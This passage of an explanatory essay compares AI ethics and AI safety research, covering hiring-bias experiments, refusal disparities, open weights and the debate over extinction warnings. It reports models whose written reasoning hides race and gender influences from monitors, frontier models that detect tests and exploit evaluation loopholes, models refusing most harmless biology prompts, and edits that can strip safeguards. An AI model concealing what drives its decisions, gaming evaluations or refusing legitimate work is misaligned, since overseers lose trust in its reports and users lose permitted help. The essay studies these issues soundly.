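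The two sides are closer on benchmarks. Few papers engage with the other community or combine its concerns with their own, but about three quarters of those from each side discuss what tests can establish. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh quote an ethics paper in which Eriksson and colleagues criticize many benchmarks for lacking a clear definition of what they measure. On the safety side, Levinstein and Herrmann found that a probe meant to detect whether a model represents a sentence as true might only be detecting a negation. In both cases, a test may not measure what it seems to, as with the hospital software that seemed to measure need.

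The two communities differ more on governance. Both study open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, but ethics researchers focus on responsibility and who controls the technology, while safety researchers focus on what a malicious user could do with it. Public oversight came up in 13 of the 38 safety papers that tried to connect the two fields and in only 1 of the 21 such ethics papers, although auditing and incident reporting seem like obvious shared interests.

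Some subjects appear almost entirely in one community's work. In AI ethics, these include automated decisions that people have no way to challenge, data collection without consent, software that manages workers, and the unequal effects of AI's environmental damage. Ethics researchers also involve the people affected by a system in its design, a method almost absent from safety research. Safety researchers are nearly alone in studying malicious outsiders who tamper with an agent's reward signals, AI systems that collude, systems that improve themselves, and mesa-optimization, in which training produces a model that pursues a goal of its own. They have also done nearly all the work on circuit analysis, which traces a model's computations step by step.

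These boundaries are approximate. One of the two researchers sorted the papers from titles and abstracts, and a language model coded the themes about testing and oversight. Nobody independently checked either result. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh list machine unlearning (making a model forget particular data) first as exclusive to safety and later as something both communities study. They also list chain-of-thought monitoring (reading a model's written reasoning for signs of bad behaviour) as a safety method, but researchers have already tried it on racial bias.

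### An experiment on hiring

In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (June 2025), Adam Karvonen, an independent researcher, and Samuel Marks of Anthropic applied safety researchers' tools to a standard fairness problem. They asked language models to screen job applicants. Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) helped pay for Karvonen's work.

Karvonen and Marks gave a model a description of an information technology job and a résumé, and asked it to answer yes or no on whether to interview the candidate. They used 111 real résumés and changed only the names and pronouns, to suggest that the candidate was Black or White and male or female. Economists have long used this method to study human employers, because a consistent difference in the answers can only come from what the researchers changed.

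Karvonen and Marks also put one of four instructions against discrimination in every prompt. With short, plain prompts, the instructions brought the difference in interview rates close to zero, as earlier studies had found. The researchers then added the company's name, the job's location and a description of the company's culture from its careers page, as a real employer might. In some tests they also told the model to accept only candidates in the top 10%.

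The bias came back, with interview rates differing by up to 12 percentage points. The differences consistently favoured Black candidates over White ones and women over men. The racial gap for Mistral Small 24B, an open model, grew from 2 points to 11. GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash, leading commercial models at the time, showed racial gaps of 6 to 9 points when the prompt included Meta's careers page.

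The instructions had not changed, and one of them explicitly forbade favouring disadvantaged groups. Karvonen and Marks suspected that Meta's language about diversity caused the gaps, so they deleted it, but the gaps stayed about the same size. Asking the commercial models to give brief reasons before answering removed the racial gap, but the instruction to be selective brought it back. They did not find out what caused any of these results. They argue against relying on prompts because small details interact unpredictably and an employer cannot test every combination.

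### What they changed inside the models

Karvonen and Marks therefore edited the models themselves. As a language model processes text, each layer produces long lists of numbers called activations. Researchers can treat each list as a point in space, where a difference in a concept such as gender often corresponds to a particular direction.

To find the direction for race, Karvonen and Marks fed each model a set of artificial decision problems and averaged its activations separately for Black and White people. They subtracted one average from the other and rescaled the result, so that a few unusually variable numbers would not dominate. They did the same for gender. Then, while the model was reading the real résumés, they moved every activation to the midpoint between the two groups along each direction. For one direction the formula is:

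*v′ = v − (v·u − b)u*

Here *v* is the original activation, *u* is the direction (with length 1), *v·u* is how far the activation lies along it, and *b* is the midpoint. If the White examples average 4 along the race direction and the Black examples average −2, the midpoint is 1. The edit moves activations at 3 and −1.5 to 1, so this direction no longer distinguishes the candidates. Everything at right angles to the direction stays the same.

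The method requires access to a model's internals, so Karvonen and Marks used it only on four open models. It always brought the gap below 2.5 points, and usually below 1. It also worked when they removed names and signalled race through membership of a university's alumni network, such as that of Howard, a historically Black university, instead of Georgetown's. This is impressive because the directions came from artificial problems in which race was much more obvious.

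The edit lowered scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, by less than half a point for two of the models, 1.1 points for Gemma-3 27B and 3.7 points for Gemma-3 12B. It also had the unwanted effect of changing how many candidates the models accepted. In the realistic setting, Gemma-3 12B's acceptance rate rose from 53.5% to 67.0%, while Mistral's fell from 39.7% to 32.9%.

Karvonen and Marks attribute these changes mainly to correcting bias, but that cannot explain the full rise in Gemma's rate. If two equally large groups differ by 12 points, raising the less favoured group to the other's level increases the overall rate by only 6 points. Gemma's rate rose by 13.5 points, so the edit must also have made the model more lenient generally. An employer would need to check for such side effects before using the edited model.

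### What the stated reasoning left out

The models' explanations are the part of the experiment that matters most for safety. If a model writes out its reasoning before it acts, a person or another model can check it for signs of deception or other bad behaviour. This only works if the reasoning includes whatever influenced the decision.

Karvonen and Marks searched the explanations from biased tests for keywords and had GPT-4o review them, but found none that mentioned race or gender. They then looked more closely at Claude 4 Sonnet, which had extra training in reasoning, in a test where it favoured Black and female candidates by 10 to 11 points. Changing the candidate's apparent identity changed the decision for 63 résumés, and the reasoning did not acknowledge race or gender for any of them.

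One résumé described about 20 years of military and government IT work. The model recommended an interview when the name on it was "Tamika Williams", calling the skills transferable, but rejected the candidate when the name was "Todd Baker", citing a lack of experience at modern technology companies. Either explanation would look reasonable on its own, so the researchers could see the bias only by comparing the two.

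Matched pairs of résumés, a fairness method, help safety researchers show that a model's reasoning omits something. This is usually hard because nobody knows for certain what caused the model's decision, but with a matched pair the researcher does know.

The editing technique also has roots in fairness research. According to Karvonen and Marks, earlier researchers tried to erase protected attributes, such as gender, from the numbers that represent words, so that a simple classifier could not recover them. Others later used related methods to remove a language model's tendency to refuse requests. Karvonen and Marks took their version from a paper on refusals and applied it to race and gender.

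### Follow-ups in 2026

In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) automated the search for influences missing from a model's stated reasoning. They reused Karvonen and Marks's hiring data and added loan and university applications. One language model proposed attributes that might matter and wrote matching versions of each application with and without them. The researchers then counted how often a second model changed its decision. They excluded an attribute if the second model gave it as a reason in more than 30% of those cases.

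They tested seven models and found hidden preferences for women and for minority applicants in all three tasks. In hiring the effects were mostly 3 to 5 points, smaller than in the earlier experiment. Their method also found preferences they had not specified in advance, including one for Spanish speakers in one model's hiring decisions and one for formal writing in some loan decisions. To check the method, they gave a model secret biases through its instructions, and the method found 85% of them.

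Their results also qualify the earlier finding that the reasoning never mentioned race or gender. In many tests, Arcuschin and colleagues had to set these attributes aside because the models had cited them. Grok 4.1 Fast mentioned one race-related attribute in 67.5% of its ordinary answers, compared with 6% for GPT-4.1. The filter sometimes mistook a passing mention for a reason, so these figures may overstate how often the models gave the attribute as a reason, but models clearly differ in whether their written reasoning reveals a bias.

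The direction of the bias varies too. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) tested fourteen models, each on 24,024 pairs of applicants. GPT-3.5-turbo, from 2023, favoured White names by 2.12 points. Every later model either showed no clear difference or favoured Black names, by up to 3.01 points. The paper describes a reversal between generations of models, but GPT-3.5-turbo is the only model it tested from the older generation.

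In a newer study, *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) asked five models, most of them fairly old, to estimate salaries for matched résumés. All five gave the male versions higher salaries on average, by about 1% to 3%. However, the résumés described the candidates differently, using words such as "technical" for a man and "understanding" for a woman. With identical descriptions, the male name, title and pronouns still raised the estimate in three of four models acting as an ordinary recruiter, but in only one of four acting as a senior expert.

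A developer who tested only interview decisions could therefore conclude that a model favours women, while one who tested only salaries might conclude the opposite. This benchmark problem affects safety tests just as much, because good behaviour on one task is weak evidence of good behaviour on another.

### Where the sharing stops

When papers engage with the other community's positions, they mostly discuss values and governance. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found that 31% of the critical bridging papers dealt with moral reasoning as a remedy and 25% with methods for learning what people want, compared with 10% of the disengaged papers in each case. A typical bridging paper takes a safety method for training a model on human preferences and considers whose preferences it should use.

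Robustness, the ability of a system to withstand attacks and unfamiliar conditions, was a topic in 20% of the disengaged papers but in none of the 59 bridging papers or the 32 confrontational papers. At the 20% rate, about 12 of the bridging papers would have covered it.

Part of this gap comes from the scoring, which counts a paper as bridging only if it discusses the other community's positions. Researchers writing about robustness seldom have a reason to do that. Karvonen and Marks cite *Gender Shades* but do not discuss the dispute between the communities, so their paper would probably score low on engagement despite what it takes from fairness research. The map must miss other borrowing of this kind.

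But the scoring probably isn't the whole explanation. A paper can count as compartmentalized coexistence without discussing the other community's positions, yet only one of those 72 papers dealt with noisy or unusual data, compared with 12% of the disengaged papers. Discrimination came up as a risk in 47% of the bridging papers and 35% of the disengaged ones, but techniques for measuring or reducing unfairness appeared in 18% to 25% of the papers in the three rarer modes and 30% of the disengaged ones. These smaller differences could be due to chance, but they also suggest that researchers who write about both communities' concerns seldom contribute the technical methods of either.

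## Where the two agendas conflict

Two communities can study the same faults and still want different laws or products. Some of their disagreements are about emphasis, and a government with enough time and money could settle these by doing what both sides want. In a real conflict, giving one side what it wants makes matters worse for the other.

### Which systems to regulate

A simple scoring formula can discriminate even though it can't copy itself to another computer or resist a shutdown. Suppose a landlord gives rental applicants three points for a past eviction case, two for a low credit score and one for an address in certain neighbourhoods, and turns away anyone with four points or more. If landlords take Black tenants to court more often, the formula will reject more Black applicants.

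Ethics researchers can point to a long record of harm from narrow AI systems, each built for one job. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2025), a survey of evidence by 96 experts, lists racial bias in face recognition, predictions of reoffending and healthcare tools.

A law triggered by computing power would miss the landlord's formula. Fitting it to the records of 10,000 past tenants would take well under a billion (10⁹) arithmetic operations. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵. A computing threshold can also miss systems that worry safety researchers. According to Bengio's 2025 report, models trained on biological data often need less computing power than other general-purpose models.

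A law triggered by use would cover the formula, because housing is on its list, but it has a different gap. A frontier developer (a company that trains the most capable general-purpose models) may run a new model internally for months before anyone uses it to choose tenants, and safety researchers would want somebody to test it during those months.

Another question is who should be held responsible for the harm. One expert surveyed for *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) wanted to hold users more responsible than developers, arguing that nobody can make a general-purpose technology harmless and keep it useful. But a landlord who rents a model from a large company can't inspect or repair it, so a law that covers only users leaves out the people best able to fix the fault.

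Legislators don't have to choose between the two agendas. The AI Act has both a computing threshold and a list of high-risk uses, including recruitment and credit scoring. The disagreement is therefore mostly about emphasis, although legislators with little time may pass only one kind of law.

### Whether the systems work

Deborah Raji and three colleagues raised a more basic objection in *The Fallacy of AI Functionality* (2022). They argued that many AI products don't do what their sellers promise, and that people who fear AI will pursue a badly chosen objective assume the industry can build systems that carry out objectives at all. Meanwhile, broken products deny people jobs, benefits and medical care.

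According to Bengio's 2025 report, GPT-4 scored around the top 10% on a simulated bar exam, but did substantially worse under other test conditions or when compared only with people who had passed at the first attempt. Some lawyers relied on the headline result and got into professional trouble over the model's mistakes. Other systems cited court precedents that did not exist and invented a reduced fare for bereaved airline passengers.

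Häggström, answering for the safety researchers, argues that evolution produced human intelligence by a crude search, and that it would be bizarre if this search had found the best possible design. He also thinks lists of GPT-4's reasoning mistakes prove little, because people make such mistakes too.

Events since then favour Häggström on frontier models. In February, Bengio, Clare and colleagues reported in *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) that leading systems had reached gold-medal standard on International Mathematical Olympiad questions and could reliably do some programming tasks that take a person half an hour. By November, the evaluator METR reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (2026) that public models could complete tasks that take a person up to 27 hours, with a 50% success rate. Bengio and colleagues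 also found that models now more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations. A model that does this is working well, though not in the way its testers wanted. Nobody can now dismiss loss of control by arguing that AI is too incompetent to pursue a complicated goal.

Raji's argument still holds for much of the software people encounter. A benefits office could not use a system that fails half the time, even if it sometimes completes very hard tasks. Many offices also use cheap, old products that have gained nothing from progress at the frontier. The systems that solved olympiad problems still had trouble counting objects in a picture. Safety researchers could support requiring sellers to show that a product works for its stated purpose, because the requirement doesn't depend on any view about superintelligence.

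AI safety researchers have their own reason to work with the fairness community. Bengio's 2025 report distinguishes active loss of control, in which a system undermines its overseers, from passive loss of control, in which people hand over decisions and stop checking them. The passive kind doesn't require a highly capable system. The doctors who corrected only a small part of the bias in their hospital's software had already begun to lose control in this way.

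### Filters that remove the wrong text

Safeguards are a harder case because a measure that makes a model safer for most people can make it worse for some. *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices* (Xu, Pathak and colleagues, 2021) tested four methods of stopping GPT-2, an early language model, from producing toxic text, and all four reduced toxicity.

To see what else the methods did, they measured perplexity, which is higher the worse a model predicts a text. A perplexity of 4 means the model predicted the text as well as if it had been choosing each word from four equally likely options. One method multiplied perplexity by 2.1 on harmless tweets in the English typical of White Americans, and by 4.3 on harmless tweets containing words such as "gay" or "Muslim".

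Dialect made an even bigger difference. Before any detoxification, GPT-2's perplexity was about three times as high on tweets in African American English as on equivalent tweets in White-aligned English. After another detoxification method was applied at high strength, it was almost 400 times as high. This probably exaggerates the practical damage, because the method's default setting pushes perplexity close to infinity and its developers still used it to generate text. Human ratings are easier to interpret. When a prompt was in African American English, readers found that every detoxified model stayed on topic less well than the original.

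Xu and colleagues traced the problem to the training data. Raters unfamiliar with the dialect had marked harmless comments as toxic. This is another case of biased labels, because the ratings were used as a proxy for harm. Many truly toxic comments were also attacks on minorities, so the software learned to associate the names of those minorities with toxicity.

Developers filter the text they use to train language models. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (2021) examined a banned-word list used to filter a large collection of web text. The list removed 42% of documents classified as African American English and 32% of those classified as Hispanic-aligned, compared with 6.2% of those classified as White-aligned. In *Data Caricatures* (2025), Deas, Vente and colleagues tested 16 newer automated filters and found that 13 were more likely to remove African American text than White-aligned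 text.

These two results are weaker than they look because both depend on the same classifier for African American English, which was trained on tweets. Deas and colleagues had native speakers check a sample of web texts. Of those the classifier rated at least 80% likely to be in the dialect, fewer than a third contained any of its features, and many were lists of search terms and rappers' names. Some of what the filters removed was therefore junk, and nobody knows how much real African American English they removed with it. Xu's experiment avoids this problem because it compared versions of the same tweets.

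### Who gets refused

Modern models also protect people by refusing requests. Several recent tests measured whether refusals depend on who is asking or who the request is about.

*Dialect vs Demographics* (Haq and Saldías, 2026) tested two small open models by giving them the openings of Wikipedia sentences and asking for a one-sentence response. In some prompts, the user introduced himself as a Black, White or Singaporean sales executive. Alibaba's Qwen 3 never refused, but Google's Gemma 3 failed to respond properly 7.5 percentage points more often when the user said he was Black than when he said he was White.

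Haq and Saldías blame safety filters that react to the word "Black", but their own counts make this doubtful. Of Gemma's 1,743 failures, only 38 were outright refusals, and users who introduced themselves as White received the most of these (15). In the other cases Gemma evaded the task, for example by asking for the full prompt. Black users received the most evasions, which are still worse service, but it seems more likely that Gemma misunderstood these prompts than that a safety filter blocked them. Haq and Saldías also report that writing in dialect gets a user past the filters. Yet Gemma evaded 116 prompts in African American English and 95 in standard English with no introduction. The improvement for African American English therefore comes from leaving out the introduction, not from the dialect.

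Whether a model refuses can also depend on whom the prompt is about. Kashif, Sadek and colleagues (2026) asked three small models about everyday situations in *Refusal Is Not Scored*, such as renting a room to an American or a North Korean with a mental health condition. Llama 3.1 refused 43 of 60 prompts about North Koreans and 20 of 60 about Americans. When the prompts asked what action to take, for instance on housing assistance, it refused 58 about North Koreans and 33 about Americans. The other two models answered every prompt.

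Bias audits often discard refusals before scoring, so an auditor could miss this difference completely. Putting the refusals back did not help, because most of the seven scoring tools that Kashif and colleagues tried either flagged nearly everything or scored polite refusals as unbiased. The second error made the model look fairer to North Koreans the more often it refused them. One tool, a dictionary of hateful words, appeared to detect the gap, but only because it split "can't" in two and "can" was in the dictionary.

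Other tests give a mixed picture:

- *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) compared how often language models refuse prompts that mention different groups. After adjusting for how toxic the prompts were, it found gaps of up to 1.16% in Llama 3 8B and 2.16% in another model, Teuken. Llama also refused to respond to the sentence "Judaism is my heritage and my identity."
- *VISTA* (2026) tested six models that read images. Qwen2-VL refused 50.8% of the time when the person pictured was Asian and 35.4% when the person was Black. Four of the other models hardly ever refused.
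- Khorramrouz and Levy (2025), in *Characterizing Selective Refusal Bias in Large Language Models*, put 41 groups into 800 hateful requests. The models generally refused more often when the target was Jewish, Muslim, Mexican or transgender than when it was American, French or male.

Fairness researchers who want equal treatment would call that last result a fault, while those who give priority to vulnerable groups might call it good design.

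So refusals do vary by group in some models, but by very different amounts, and many of the models tested were small or old. There is clearer evidence that cautious frontier models refuse harmless requests. In *RefusalBench* (2026), Claude Opus 4.7 refused 76.6% of harmless biology research prompts and GPT-5.5 refused 57.9%. Several other models refused almost nothing, including the risky prompts. The two agendas conflict here because a developer who tightens a safeguard against biological weapons will usually turn away more honest scientists too. Reporting refusal rates by group, as Kashif and colleagues recommend, would at least show which groups are most affected. Safety evaluators already count refusals, so this would take little extra work.

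### Publishing a model's weights

A model's weights are the numbers it learned in training. Once a developer publishes them, anyone can alter the model, and nobody can recall the copies.

Safety researchers' main argument against publishing the weights of dangerous models is that a company can block a user or repair a safeguard when the model runs on its own servers, but can do neither for a copy on someone else's computer. Bengio's 2025 report describes models whose developers left dangerous viral sequences out of the training data. Other people later added those sequences to the published models for beneficial purposes, but an attacker could do the same.

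The case for openness is that if a few companies keep all the best models to themselves, they have the power to decide what the models refuse, which dialects they handle well and who may inspect them. Gebru, Bender and their co-authors were concerned about this concentration of power when they criticized the pause letter. Outside auditors also depend on open models. Karvonen and Marks could remove racial bias by changing the internals of four open models, but could only change the prompts for commercial ones. However, auditors may need more than the weights. Deas and colleagues could not examine the text Llama 3 learned from, even though its weights are public.

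The two agendas conflict over publishing model weights, because auditors and attackers need the same access. Karvonen and Marks adapted their edit from research on removing a model's refusals. Anyone who can make a hiring model ignore race can probably also remove a chatbot's safeguards, and a developer can't publish weights for auditors alone. A small model that gives an attacker no more information than a library would is safe enough to publish. For the most capable models, whether to publish depends on how much they would help an attacker and whether companies would give outside auditors enough access without publication.

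### Whose values

When a system does harm, safety researchers often blame a badly specified objective, as Roytburg and Miller put it, while ethics researchers ask whose interests the objective represented. That question matters in practice because developers train models on people's ratings of the models' answers, and different people rate the same answer differently.

Hiring a wider range of raters does not always help. Deas and colleagues recruited three native speakers of African American English, all with some training in linguistics. The raters largely agreed on which texts contained features of the dialect, but they agreed no more often than chance on which texts promoted stereotypes.

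Even when each group knows exactly what it wants, there may be no single answer to give the model. Suppose three equally large groups are deciding how a chatbot should respond to questions about a slur:

| Group | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Refuse | Answer with a warning | Answer plainly |
| B | Answer with a warning | Answer plainly | Refuse |
| C | Answer plainly | Refuse | Answer with a warning |

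Group C would rather be refused an answer than lectured. Two of the three groups prefer a refusal to a warning, two prefer a warning to a plain answer, and two prefer a plain answer to a refusal. Whatever the developer picks, a majority would prefer another option. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that, with three or more options, every method of combining rankings breaks at least one of a few reasonable conditions. A developer could instead ask how strongly people feel, but would then have to decide how to compare one group's anger with another's.

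Different definitions of fairness can conflict. For example, a lender might score 100 applicants from each of two groups, where 50 people in one group and 20 in the other will fail to repay.

| | Higher-default group | Lower-default group |
|---|---|---|
| People flagged as risky | 50 | 20 |
| Flagged people who do default | 40 (80%) | 16 (80%) |
| Share of all defaulters caught | 40 of 50 (80%) | 16 of 20 (80%) |
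| Reliable borrowers wrongly flagged | 10 of 50 (20%) | 4 of 80 (5%) |

In both groups, the same share of flagged borrowers default, and the lender catches the same share of defaulters. But a reliable borrower in the higher-default group is four times as likely to be wrongly refused a loan. No formula can make all three percentages equal unless the groups default at the same rate or the lender predicts perfectly. Some researchers cited in Bengio's 2025 report argue that a system can still come fairly close to satisfying several criteria at once, but someone must still choose which criterion to relax.

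Safety researchers can reasonably reply that much of their work requires agreement on only a narrow set of goals. Groups A, B and C would presumably all object to a chatbot that deceived its overseers or could not be shut down, so work on those problems can go ahead without a theory of justice. Ethics researchers can answer that an obedient system serves whoever controls it, including a discriminatory police force. Both are right. Someone would still have to decide whose values a controllable system serves, and any agreement about values would be useless without a way to make the system follow them. The real conflict is between groups of people who want different things, and neither community knows how to remove it.

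### Bias in the official risk reports

Governments commissioned the International AI Safety Report after a summit at Bletchley Park in 2023, so it influences what ministers regard as a safety problem. Roytburg and Miller cite the 2025 edition as an example of reports that focus on control and existential risk while "largely neglecting" bias and fairness.

The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024) had a section on bias, and so does the 2025 edition. The 2025 section is about eight pages long and comes immediately before a section of about ten pages on loss of control. It covers race, gender, age, disability and political opinion, and lists content filters as one source of bias.

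The complaint fits the 2026 edition much better, though it appeared two months after Roytburg and Miller released their study:

| Type of risk | Sections in 2025 | Sections in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious use | Fake content, manipulation, cyberattacks, biological and chemical attacks | Much the same |
| Malfunctions | Reliability, bias, loss of control | Reliability, loss of control |
| Systemic risks | Jobs, the global research divide, market concentration, environment, privacy, copyright | Jobs, human autonomy |

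Bengio and colleagues say they narrowed the scope to "emerging risks", meaning those that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities, and a footnote lists bias among the subjects they dropped. They wanted to complement broader assessments, including that of the United Nations' scientific panel on AI. The panel's preliminary report, *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026*, is dated 1 July 2026.

There is a fair case for this division of labour. Evidence on frontier risks is thin and disputed, so governments especially need experts to sift it. The 2026 edition also covers present harms, such as scams and sexual images made without consent. But bias also arises at the frontier, which makes it an emerging risk by the report's own definition. The 2025 edition described newly discovered kinds, such as models that respond differently to different dialects, and researchers have since found hidden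 preferences in hiring decisions by leading commercial models.

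## Whether talk of extinction takes attention from bias

Ethics researchers have complained for years that talk of existential risk takes attention, money or regulation away from present harms. Bengio and his colleagues gave critics a new example when they left bias out of the 2026 International AI Safety Report. This distraction claim was in the news again in September 2026, after Jacob Coxon, who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, told the television presenter Anderson Cooper that humans might not be here in five years. In *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* (2026), the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus replied that a constant focus on "absurd end-of-the-world fantasies" had made matters worse. Four days later, in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, Lennard (2026) argued that people who see only a choice between apocalypse and redemption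 overlook data centres and AI weapons, while executives get very rich.

Timnit Gebru, who now runs the Distributed AI Research Institute, also questions the companies' motives. In a Democracy Now! interview on 1 October, *The Real Existential Risk Is AI CEOs Avoiding Oversight* (2026), she said that Musk, Altman and Amodei market their "faulty, unreliable systems" as superintelligent and lobby for "self-policing and self-regulation" so that nobody can hold them "liable through existing laws". She called this regulatory capture, in which an industry gains control of the rules meant to restrain it. Two days earlier, President Trump and leading AI executives had signed a set of voluntary safety standards (Goodman, 2026, *The Real Existential Risk Is AI Company CEOs*). Gebru discussed the subject again in November in a podcast episode, *The real danger of AI (w/ Timnit Gebru)*. The host, Duran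 (2026), asked whether the apocalypse story was a marketing scheme to seize natural resources and consolidate power.

The claim about motives and the claim about distraction could each be true without the other. A company might spread fear of extinction to escape lawsuits, but fail because frightened voters demand stricter laws. Sincere warnings might also unintentionally draw attention away from bias.

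Ball says in *We're all going to die, but not from AI* that the AI industry imposed the extinction story. This gets the history wrong, because Bostrom and Yudkowsky were warning about superintelligence before OpenAI or Anthropic existed. The companies did give the story a much larger audience, and some of their staff seem to believe it. Marcus rejects Coxon's forecast but valued his account for showing what people inside the two companies think. But a sincere belief can also benefit the person who holds it, and an executive who fears extinction has the same financial reasons as any other to avoid being sued over a faulty product.

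### The claim step by step

People on both sides often assert that warnings of extinction do or don't distract from present harms, without giving any evidence. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, collected versions of the distraction claim from articles, blog posts and interviews and rebuilt it as a formal argument. According to its first premise, talk of extinction has four effects:

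1. It increases hype about AI and investment in it.
2. It lets technology executives dominate public debate while they argue for self-regulation.
3. It lets AI companies steer the debate towards future risks.
4. It leads politicians to propose laws about future AI.

The second premise is that these effects distract from present harms. For each effect, Swoboda and colleagues ask whether it happens, whether talk of extinction causes it, and whether it leaves less attention for present harms.

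They find little evidence of causation. Investment in generative AI rose nearly eightfold in a year, to $25.2 billion, but the recent release of ChatGPT more simply explains both the investment and the fear. Executives are prominent in debates about AI, but they were also prominent in debates about tobacco and energy, where they usually played down the risks. Companies also respond to present harms when these damage their brands. In 2024, for example, Google's chief executive called biased images from its Gemini model "unacceptable", and the company took the feature offline.

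Swoboda and colleagues add that it would be risky for a company to use fear of extinction to avoid regulation, because frightened politicians might regulate it more. This point is weaker than it sounds, because an AI company that warns of superintelligence is mostly talking about a product it hasn't built yet, whereas a tobacco company that admitted a risk of cancer would have been talking about cigarettes already on sale. The AI company also advertises how powerful its technology is by giving the warning, and it can still deny responsibility for a chatbot's errors today.

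Swoboda and colleagues point out that California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed bills against deepfakes in 2024 and vetoed a bill on catastrophic risks from the largest models. President Biden's executive order on AI also covered bias, fraud and job losses, but it did not last. *Regulating AI* (Migineishvili, Thakur and colleagues, 2026) describes how the Trump administration began dismantling Biden's AI policies after the 2024 election. The administration called them barriers to innovation, so federal protection against biased systems weakened for a reason unrelated to extinction.

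The voluntary standards of September 2026 fit the complaint about self-regulation better than any example available to Swoboda and colleagues when they wrote. But the administration was already removing rules, and it might well have preferred voluntary standards regardless of what anyone said about extinction.

Swoboda and colleagues conclude that the claim that talk of extinction distracts from bias is largely unsupported. One of them, Risto Uuk, works for the Future of Life Institute, which published the pause letter, so he has a stake in the answer. Finding little evidence of distraction also doesn't show that there is none. Swoboda and colleagues accept that there may be some trade-offs. For example, removing bias from training data might do little to prevent a catastrophe, so a regulator with a fixed budget would have to choose between the two goals.

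### Three experiments with headlines

The best evidence on distraction concerns ordinary readers. In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) report three online experiments they ran in 2024 with 10,800 people, none of whom took part in more than one. They balanced the samples for gender and political ideology. Study 1 had 3,000 participants in the United States, Study 2 had 1,500 there and 1,500 in the United Kingdom, and Study 3 had 4,800 in the United States.

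Each study had four groups. One read five headlines, with their opening lines, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. A second read five about AI's immediate harms, and a third read five about its benefits. The control group read nothing. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times, so that the groups would read about different subjects in the same style.

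Participants then rated statements about each kind of outcome. For *capability*, they rated how likely AI was to cause a problem or be capable of causing it. After Study 1, Hoes and Gilardi realized that this question might mix two things, so in Study 2 they asked separately about *likelihood* (whether an outcome would occur within ten years) and *impact* (how significant it would be if it did). They used all three measures in Study 3.

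The table shows how the extinction headlines changed the average ratings. The number in brackets is the adjusted P-value, roughly the probability of a difference at least this large if the headlines had no effect, corrected for testing many hypotheses. Researchers usually call a result significant if it is below 0.05.

| What people rated | Scale | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
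| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1–5 | +0.28 (under 0.01) | – | +0.25 (0.01) |
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1–10 | – | – | +0.31 (0.25) |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | 1–5 | +0.18 (under 0.01) | – | +0.12 (0.22) |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | 1–10 | – | – | +0.14 (0.56) |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | 1–10 | – | +0.36 (0.37) | +0.07 (0.71) |
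| Impact of immediate harm | 1–10 | – | −0.42 (0.051) | +0.11 (0.67) |

Reading about extinction made people somewhat more worried about it, but did not reliably make them less worried about immediate harms. In six of the seven estimates, worry about immediate harms increased, though only one of these increases was statistically significant.

The exception fits the claim that talk of extinction distracts from immediate harms. In Study 2, people who had read about extinction rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on the ten-point scale, though the difference only just missed significance. The fall did not reappear in Study 3, and the published P-value suggests that result is hard to reconcile with a fall of more than about 0.2 points. However, Study 3 had no British participants, so extinction headlines might still have this effect in Britain.

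Participants in Study 3 thought that AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and that immediate harms were more likely. Yet they rated the impact of the two about equally. It is odd to rate a catastrophe for humanity as no more significant than biased decisions or lost jobs, so these ratings may be a poor guide to how people weigh harms against each other.

Hoes said in a University of Zurich press release that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" take attention from present ones. The LessWrong post *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* goes further, citing the experiments as showing that the distraction claim "simply is not true".

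The experiments don't support such a broad conclusion. Their control group read nothing, so they cannot detect what is lost when a story about extinction replaces one about bias. If a newspaper editor with room for one AI story chooses extinction over biased hiring software, readers never learn about the software. The ratings also didn't make participants choose between harms. A person can give every harm an eight out of ten, whereas a legislator has to decide which bill to work on that month. Hoes and Gilardi did ask some participants to sign a petition and rank outcomes, but their published test of the distraction claim relies on the ratings.

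The experiments also tested only individuals. In *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026) accept them as evidence that talk of extinction does not distract individual readers from bias, but consider its effects on public agendas, funding, expertise and regulators' attention still unknown.

### Editors and regulators

Extinction was a small part of news coverage of AI's harms. For *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms*, Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025) collected English-language articles that news outlets in 27 countries published between January 2022 and October 2024. They used GPT-4o to list the negative effects of AI that each article mentioned, which produced 47,731 effects from 16,312 articles. About half were risks to society, while existential risks made up about 7% to 9% in several regions.

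These figures are inconclusive because "risks to society" is a broad category, and we can't tell from it how much of the coverage concerned bias. An average over almost three years could also obscure a surge. Domínguez Hernández, Katell and colleagues argue in *Mapping the individual, social, and biospheric impacts of Foundation Models* (2024) that English-language media amplified catastrophic risks throughout 2023.

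Domínguez Hernández and colleagues also argue that the same narrow focus dominated the British government's AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park and the G7's discussions of AI, known as the Hiroshima process. They call the result a "visibility gap" between real harms and speculative ones. To fill it, they reviewed 167 papers and sorted the harms into 14 categories, including discrimination. Their review shows that officials had plenty of research on present harms to draw on. But the researchers did not systematically analyse what officials discussed, and the newest paper they reviewed dates from October 2023, the month before the summit.

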